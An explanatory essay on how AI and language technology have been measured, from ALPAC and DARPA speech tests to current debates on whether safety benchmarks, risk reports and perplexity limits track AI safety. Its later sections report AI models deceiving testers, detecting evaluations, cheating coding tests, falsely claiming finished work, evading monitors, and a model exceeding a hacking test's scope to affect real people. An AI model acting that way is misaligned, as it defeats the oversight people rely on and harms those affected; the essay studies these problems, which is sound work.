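In October 1963 the sponsors asked for a review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met the following April, under John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no computer had translated general scientific text without human help and that there was no immediate prospect of this. It printed four recent systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system had translated the Russian term for guinea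 pigs as "maritime piglets". The sentences from the 1954 demonstration were easier to read because the demonstration had used easy material.

The committee also cited a study in which people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editors could correct the output, but the committee found that the US Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 words for edited machine translation when outside translators charged $33.

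ALPAC wanted the government to support research on language as a science and to develop practical ways of evaluating translations. The psychologist John Carroll contributed an evaluation study as an appendix, and Hutchins (1996) considers some of the appendices as influential as the report itself. ALPAC did not recommend abandoning the subject, but funders mostly acted on its negative conclusions. Only a small number of American institutions still had machine translation projects when the journalist Bryce Nelson (1967) reported on the committee's findings in *Science*. The first serious measurements of machine translation therefore helped to end its funding, and ending it was defensible on the evidence available in 1966.

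### Pierce's letter and a target that did not help

In 1969 Pierce published a letter about speech recognition in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that the subject attracted money through glamour and deceit, and that researchers built elaborate systems without learning anything certain from them. Outsiders could not tell the work from wishful thinking. In *Speech Pattern Processing*, Moore quotes Pierce's complaint that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

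Some researchers who rejected Pierce's conclusion admitted that experiments in the field were often hard to interpret. The best systems recognised about 95 per cent of words from a vocabulary of 100, but such results depended on the words, the speaker and the room. Moore, a British student who began working on speech recognition in 1972, was surprised to find no established way to compare systems. By 1975 he had devised a method that measured how much noise would reduce a human listener's accuracy to the machine's. This allowed for some vocabularies being harder than others, but the field as a whole did not adopt it.

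The US defence research agency, now called DARPA, meanwhile started a five-year project on speech understanding in 1971, with about $15m. The project had a clear criterion for success. A system had to handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the criterion, with an error rate of about 5 per cent. DARPA ended the project anyway and did not return to the subject for about ten years.

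Each team had chosen its own task, which made the results hard to compare. Harpy answered requests for documents, and its grammar allowed an average of about 33 possible words at each point in a sentence. A rival system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, which answered questions about travel budgets, understood only 44 per cent of sentences but had to choose among nearly 200 words at each point. Nobody could say how much of Harpy's lead came from a better method and how much from an easier task. DARPA could use the results to judge whether the project had succeeded, but not to decide which approach to fund next.

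### The common task method

Charles Wayne, a career official in the American defence and intelligence agencies, persuaded DARPA to try again in the mid-1980s. Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Wayne's approach, now called the common task method, has four parts.

1. The sponsor gives every team the same training data, such as recordings of speech with correct transcripts.
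2. It keeps a separate test set hidden until the teams have finished building their systems.
3. A computer program scores every system's answers by the same published rule.
4. A neutral body runs the test. For DARPA this was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

DARPA ran its first benchmark test of this kind for speech recognition in March 1987. Machine translation followed, helped by a team at IBM that had trained a statistical system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French.

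Potential users in the defence department and researchers both disliked the idea of a shared test at first. The users said that measuring could not turn water into petrol, and the researchers complained that it was like being back in the first year of school. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, whose account Church and Hestness summarise, the test won both groups over because it worked. Funders could start a programme with some protection against the glamour and deceit that Pierce had complained about, and continue it because they could see the error falling. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Many groups also joined without DARPA money because they wanted the data and the chance to compare methods.

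The test also helped settle an old argument over whether to build expert knowledge of grammar and phonetics into programs. Many researchers had expected progress to come from doing so, but Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used large amounts of data to estimate which words were likely to follow one another and how they were likely to sound. Jelinek used to joke that his system improved whenever a linguist left the team. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) ranked Jelinek's part in establishing competitive evaluation as a standard research method above his technical contributions. Without common scores, the two camps could have kept judging each other's papers by which school of thought they came from, as Church and Hestness say reviewers used to do.

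### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition is word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with a human transcript, called the reference, in the way that requires the fewest corrections. It then counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

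Suppose a doctor says "the patient should not take this drug with any alcohol", which is ten words, and the system writes "the patient should take this drug with an old alcohol". It has deleted "not", substituted "an" for "any" and inserted "old". That makes three errors in ten words, or 30 per cent. The missing "not" reverses the doctor's advice, but it counts as one error, the same as writing "an" for "any".

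One of the best-known tests uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers that researchers recorded around 1990.

| Year | Developer | Word error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The test recordings changed during the 1990s, so the first figure is only roughly comparable with the others. Ignoring that change, the error fell by about 9 per cent a year. Most of the fall came from many small improvements, and progress was slow for a long stretch of the 2000s. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft reported that a deep neural network had cut the error on a standard version of the test from 23.6 to 16.1 per cent. Neural networks had been out of favour for years, but sceptics found it hard to dismiss a drop of nearly a third on a familiar test.

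### BLEU and human judgement

Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. DARPA at first paid people to judge the output, which was slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, an automatic score of how closely a translation matches one or more human versions. It calculates the share of the system's single words that also appear in a human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares (the fourth root of their product) and reduces the result if the translation is too short. If the shares are 70, 45, 30 and 20 per cent, the score is about 0.37, and a translation 10 per cent shorter than the human version would score about 0.33. In the original study BLEU scores correlated almost perfectly with human ratings, but the study compared only five sets of translations,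 two of them by people. In a NIST test in 2005, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed the following year that BLEU also underrated a system built from hand-written rules. Its translations were good but worded less like the human versions. A small difference in BLEU between two good systems is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

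Researchers soon began tuning their systems automatically to raise the BLEU score, the situation Goodhart's law describes. Church and Hestness recall that nobody expected the score to remain a useful measure, since a computer searching through huge numbers of candidate translations seemed likely to find bad ones that scored well. But translations kept improving. One safeguard was that people kept checking the results. The evaluation researcher Yvette Graham describes how, in the main annual competition, teams translate newly collected documents they have not seen, and large numbers of people rate the output without knowing which system produced it.

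### The blind test of protein structure

Biologists built a similar test without DARPA. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By the early 1990s several groups said they could predict shapes by computer, but they often tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a competition held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently worked out or will soon work out, and ask for predictions before the answers become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

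CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of four percentages, each measuring how many amino acids lie within a set distance of their true position. The four distances range from 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). A score of about 90 is comparable with laboratory accuracy. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed at roughly 40 or below for the decade up to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network, raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. A redesigned version reached 87 in 2020, and its median across all the proteins was 92.4. The organisers announced that structure prediction was largely solved for single proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

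Biologists accepted this quickly because DeepMind could not have known the answers or chosen the proteins. But CASP had offered the same fair test for more than twenty years, and progress on hard proteins was slow for much of that time. The competition made it clear to everyone when someone had succeeded and gave a company from outside the field a target, but it could not provide the method.

### Whether the test brought the progress

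The evidence that a shared test revived funding is stronger here than in any of the earlier cases. DARPA funded speech research in the 1970s with a success criterion but no common test, and stopped even though one team met the criterion. It resumed funding when it had a common test and continued for decades. AI Magazine (2020) summarises a history in which Liberman and Wayne describe ten DARPA programmes over 40 years and credit their success to quantitative goals, strong multi-year funding and the common task method. Both men took part in the programmes, as Church did in the wider revival, so none of them is neutral, but their account fits the order of events.

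The test's contribution to the technical progress is harder to judge. Between Pierce's letter and the first DARPA benchmark, computing power per dollar rose several hundredfold, and digital text and recordings became much easier to obtain. Jelinek's group had begun its statistical work at IBM in 1972, well before DARPA's tests, and IBM paid for it. The test probably did more to spread the statistical approach than to create it. Teams that joined for the scores also received the shared recordings, which gave them the training data that statistical methods needed. A sponsor might have obtained some of the same benefit by releasing the data without a competition.

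The funding also returned as long, steady support rather than a sharp rise. This history is therefore better evidence for the weak claim about measurement than for what happens when a field receives a lot of money at once.

### The costs of a fixed test

Church and Hestness think the field is better off with evaluation, but they worry about "mindless metrics". Papers report better numbers with less explanation of why a method works, and published rankings rarely show whether the difference between two systems is larger than chance would produce. They also describe "Godfrey's gap", named after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much worse on sponsors' real tasks than on academic tests.

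In 2017 IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5 per cent on the Switchboard test but 10.3 per cent on a similar set of calls between friends and relatives. IBM's researchers pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training recordings, so a system could score well partly because it had learned their voices. This overlap weakens Microsoft's 2016 claim that machines had matched professional transcribers.

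Researchers neglected differences that the average score did not show. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from five large companies on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 19 per cent for white speakers and 35 per cent for Black speakers. Companies could have used the same measure to find this gap earlier, but the usual tests did not require separate results for each group. In 2018 Samuel Läubli and colleagues found a similar problem in translation when they re-examined a Chinese–English system that Microsoft had described as equal to human translators. Judges who saw one sentence at a time rated its accuracy about as highly as a professional's, but judges who saw whole documents preferred the professional's translation.

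### Why these tasks could be scored

A hidden test set needs correct answers that someone other than the competitors can supply. Most people can write down what they hear, even if they can't explain how they recognise the words, so DARPA could buy transcripts long before any machine could produce them. Bilingual people could likewise supply translations, though these were less exact as answers. The designers of AI safety benchmarks often lack correct answers to score against. Even in speech and language, scoring became less reliable once machines were nearly as good as the people who had written the answers. Church and Hestness say that this problem held back work on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on for decades, because human experts disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the machine, and an automatic score could not distinguish a mistake from a difference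 of opinion.

Nobody can tell a protein's shape by looking at its list of amino acids, so laboratories had to supply CASP's answers. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century and placed in a public database. At the commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17bn.

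## Whether current tests of AI systems track safety

Speech researchers could score a machine because people could supply the correct transcript. Tests of what an AI system can do mostly work the same way, since a maths problem has an answer and a program either runs or crashes. Safety researchers want to know whether a system will avoid causing serious harm once people rely on it, including in situations nobody has tried, and they have no answer key for that. They have hundreds of safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but it is often unclear what a good score on one means.

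### Karnofsky's four problems

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022) that he wished AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash-test cars and drive new models on quiet roads, which gives them a fairly good idea of what will happen in traffic. If they miss a fault, the usual result is a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gave four reasons why a good test result could be much less reassuring for an AI system than for a car.

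The Lance Armstrong problem is that a system may be hiding its bad behaviour. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while officials were disqualifying many of his rivals for doping, and investigators concluded only years later that he had run a very sophisticated doping programme himself. Suppose developers change how they train a system and then catch it deceiving people less often. Its test score improves whether it has become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch it.

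The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

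In the King Lear problem, the good behaviour is real but depends on who has power. Lear's two elder daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and showed their contempt once they had it. Developers can test a system only while they are still able to retrain it or shut it down. They cannot safely give it a real chance to take control. Karnofsky compared this with Volkswagen, which programmed cars to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guessed that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and by working out how the cheating device operated. Neither method is easy to apply to AI, because the equivalent of a road test would be too dangerous and researchers still understand little of how large models work inside.

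Karnofsky's "lab mice problem" was that the AI systems of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him, such as manipulating their supervisors, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. He expected the problem to be temporary, and it has already eased. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for what models do when given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers now have plenty of real misbehaviour to study, although Karnofsky also feared that by this stage companies would be moving too fast to make good use of it.

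Karnofsky's last concern was the first contact problem. If AI systems became far more capable than people, they might think in ways that nobody could follow, so preparing for them would be like preparing to meet extraterrestrials. Safety methods that had worked on earlier systems could stop working without any visible sign.

He ended with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child designs. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want to steal the money, but all of them can give good answers.

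Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. He thought the listed difficulties were real but that an important one was missing, which is that a capable system can discover that deceiving people is often a good way to achieve a goal. He compared this to training a system to believe that the Earth is flat, which is easy if the system is weak. A stronger system will learn some trigonometry, geography and facts about shadows for innocent reasons, and may one day combine them and work out that the Earth is round. Developers could not have caught the idea earlier, because until then the system had only the separate pieces of knowledge.

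If Soares is right, a system could pass an honesty test without hiding anything and no longer be honest a few months later. Better tests would then help less than Karnofsky's list suggests, because the difficulty comes from the same abilities that make the system useful. Similarly, HIV vaccine researchers could count infections accurately and still had no vaccine. But Soares offered an argument rather than an experiment, and he admitted that he was asserting, without much defence, that stopping a system from using an advantage is as hard as stopping it from noticing a truth.

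### Judging proxies

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that nobody can measure it directly in a very advanced system, because that would mean letting the system act where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead use proxies: they ask a model questions that tempt it to lie, train smaller models to misbehave and study them, or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the system people will actually use.

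Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether the answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. A task is fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree, as they often do about what a paper's results imply. Fuzziness is not always a problem, since most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot write a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, and deciding what a proxy shows about alignment may be one such task. Capabilities researchers mostly avoid this difficulty because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

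Other sciences have recovered from bad judgements. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot count on such corrections, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is convincing for catastrophic mistakes but less convincing for smaller ones, since developers do learn from incidents such as the one at AISI.

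Combining several proxies also helps less when they share a weakness. Suppose that three tests each fail to detect a dangerous system 10 per cent of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail for the same reason, for instance because the system can tell that it is in a test, all three will miss it 10 per cent of the time, and a fourth test with the same weakness would add nothing. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials were convincing together partly because two companies ran them separately on different volunteers. Safety tests are often less independent than this, because they share methods, assumptions and even authors.

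The paper mainly criticizes the plan to have AI systems take over more and more alignment research. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain in their work will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety benchmarks may not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, to see whether those that scored well on safety benchmarks were simply the more capable ones.

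1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and the same spread, so that none counted for more than the others by accident.
3. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total.
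4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 per cent if the order is identical, zero if the rankings are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. If five models came in the same order on both lists except that the top two had swapped places, it would be 90 per cent.

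For comparison, the correlation between maths scores on the two main American college admission tests is about 82 per cent, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
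| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as one is accurate | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
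| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Researchers often used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences. But people prefer capable assistants, so a company could raise these scores by training a larger model and describe the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were open to it. They recommended that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capabilities.

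When a property correlates highly with capability, a funder has less reason to pay to improve it, because companies will probably improve it anyway while making their models more capable. The property can still be important, and more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions.

A benchmark can also be misleading for ranking different models but useful for comparing two versions of one model. One example is the Brier score, a common measure of how good a forecaster's probabilities are. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one model is 70 per cent confident in every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time, while another is 95 per cent confident and is right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.0475, a difference due entirely to accuracy. Across the chat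 models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone. But if a researcher changes how one model expresses confidence without changing its accuracy, a better Brier score does show better calibration.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero. Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP counts wrong answers about dangerous biology as safer, so capable models do badly almost by definition, and capabilities predict the ranking on WMDP about as well as they predict the ranking on QuALITY. WMDP is useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, but a weak model can score well through ignorance.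 The result for sycophancy is more worrying, because the definition of sycophancy doesn't require more capable models to flatter people more.

The exact figures call for some caution. With only 26 models, the margin of error for Chatbot Arena's correlation runs from roughly 30 to 80 per cent, so the true correlation could be low by the study's own standard. The estimate that half the benchmarks are affected depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. QuALITY, for example, is a reading test, included because researchers had used it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Those experiments test whether the supervisor can reach the right answer, which the model's raw score does not show. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are best read as historical.

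### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering. It found that 170 (81 per cent) tested only for known risks with known triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful advice. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already understood. Five covered problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but usually left out of safety tests, and only two looked for unforeseen dangers.

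Testing for known risks is sensible, and car makers do it too, but it is a mistake to treat a good result as evidence about other risks. The AISI incident shows how much a fixed list of risks can miss, because the testers were measuring hacking skill and were not checking whether the model would involve outsiders.

The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. On that measure, a model that fails 5 prompts in 100, each time with a rude joke, scores 95 per cent. A model that fails 1 in 100 by giving workable instructions for a nerve agent scores 99 per cent. If the instructions are a thousand times as harmful as a joke, the second model's expected harm per prompt is 200 times as high. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

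Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to estimate how likely a failure is in real use and how bad it would be, as engineers do for industrial plants. They warn that halving a model's score for toxic language may not halve the harm it causes. Their approach should work for common failures, because companies can count how often users ask for dangerous things. It will be much harder to apply to a system that turns against its developers, because nobody has a record of past cases to estimate the odds from.

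Safety scores can also mislead when a system is harmless only because it is too weak to do damage. Yu and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with its 2019 model, GPT-2. GPT-5 is better at almost everything, but someone could reasonably judge it less safe because GPT-2 is incapable of designing a weapon.

### Judging a safety claim without an agreed measure

Companies still have to decide whether their models are safe enough to use. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July, which raised the company's rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Nobody can check that rating against a required figure, as anyone could when Pfizer reported that its vaccine was 95 per cent effective and the FDA required 50 per cent.

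Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. For the claim about misalignment, the company relies on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately flawed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models and the results of its alignment tests. Because the same company produced all four kinds of evidence, they may share blind spots of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

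METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

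The reasons for the rating matter more here than the rating itself. Risk that is low because the models are aligned may stay low as they improve, but if it is low because they are too weak to do much damage, every new model makes the rating less secure.

The reviewers had much less information than the independent board of a vaccine trial, which can see every case. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

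METR has also examined the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can control. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Even with a set threshold and access to the data, it was still unclear whether the models had crossed it. Part of the reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot interpret it for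 themselves.

### The dispute over perplexity

Capability researchers have far more measures to choose from. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, and calculates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. But individual tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a benchmark on reproducing research results where success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum within fifteen months. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

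One measure that has not worn out is perplexity. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures how good its predictions are after pretraining. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. In general:

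Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If three words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would again be 4. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is called the pretraining loss. Perplexity and pretraining loss therefore contain the same information, and lower is better for both. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the text contains the next word.

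In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for agreed limits and for safeguards before each step up in capability.

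Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the drawbacks in detail.

Kaplan's most concrete objection is that loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability measure Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

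He also thought that companies could easily game a limit by changing their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. This would be Goodhart's law in reverse, since companies would gain from a bad score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct words a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to inspect a company's training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

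Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. If he is right, a limit meant to improve safety could make AI systems less safe. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

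Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues added that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause and could use them all at once when it ended. They still supported the proposal, because a flawed limit would slow development and companies could improve it later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argued for paying at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to building new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it, as to the usual performance measures.

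Kaplan suggested tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed reporting how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Most of these measure capability or resources. The measures of evasion and human oversight are closer to safety, but a test of evasion has the Lance Armstrong problem, since a model good at evading monitors might also hide that ability from testers.

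Both companies can at least argue from the same kind of data, and an outside body could check a perplexity limit by running every company's model on the same hidden text. Deciding when to lift the limit would be harder, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as understanding and monitoring AI well enough, which is a fuzzy judgement about safety.

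## Attempts to score progress on parts of AI safety

There is no agreed score for how safe an AI system is overall, but researchers have found ways to score progress on some narrower problems. How far scoring can extend depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can evaluate it.

1. In "number go up" research, people ask whether a clear quantity has improved, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on coding tasks.
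2. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in 2025 and found that it became misaligned in other ways too. Carlsmith also puts mathematics here, because people can check proofs.
3. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. They might try to define what it means for a machine to have goals, or plan how to align systems that do not exist yet.

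An abstract idea does not count as conceptual research in this sense if someone can test it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that other physicists could check. Work can also change category. Until models became capable enough for experiments, researchers could only argue about whether AI systems might deceive the people training them.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a weak record of judging conceptual work. He is fairly optimistic that AI systems can do much of the experimental research on alignment, and that this research will help people evaluate the rest. Bowkis and colleagues, who call hard-to-judge tasks "fuzzy", are less hopeful.

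### Performance gap recovered

Researchers have found a way to measure progress on the problem of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied it using two existing models, a weak one that stands in for the human supervisor and a strong one that stands in for the more capable system. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. The strong model may learn the mistakes, but it may already know enough to infer the intended task and outperform the weak model.

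The score for this is called performance gap recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

The student's figure is the strong model's accuracy after it has learned from the weak one. The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 per cent, the student's is 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the score is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.5. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

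The score is precise and inexpensive to calculate, but its validity depends on how much a small model supervising a larger one resembles a person supervising a system far more capable than people. The two supervisors may make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers also need the correct labels to calculate the score, and people supervising such a system would often not have them. They could use the score to choose a promising method in advance, but not to check whether the method had worked.

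### Nine agents and one number

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described an experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 that tested how quickly AI agents could raise this score. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models from Alibaba. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The training examples came from two public datasets, and the test examples came from those two and two others.

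Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could write code, train models and send its predictions to a server that returned a score. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as looking inside the strong model or giving some training examples more weight, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. Within five days the agents had reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

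The score let the agents test and discard ideas without waiting for a person to judge them, much as a funder might sort the teams in the ten-team example. Several approaches worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a final score of less than three times the human result.

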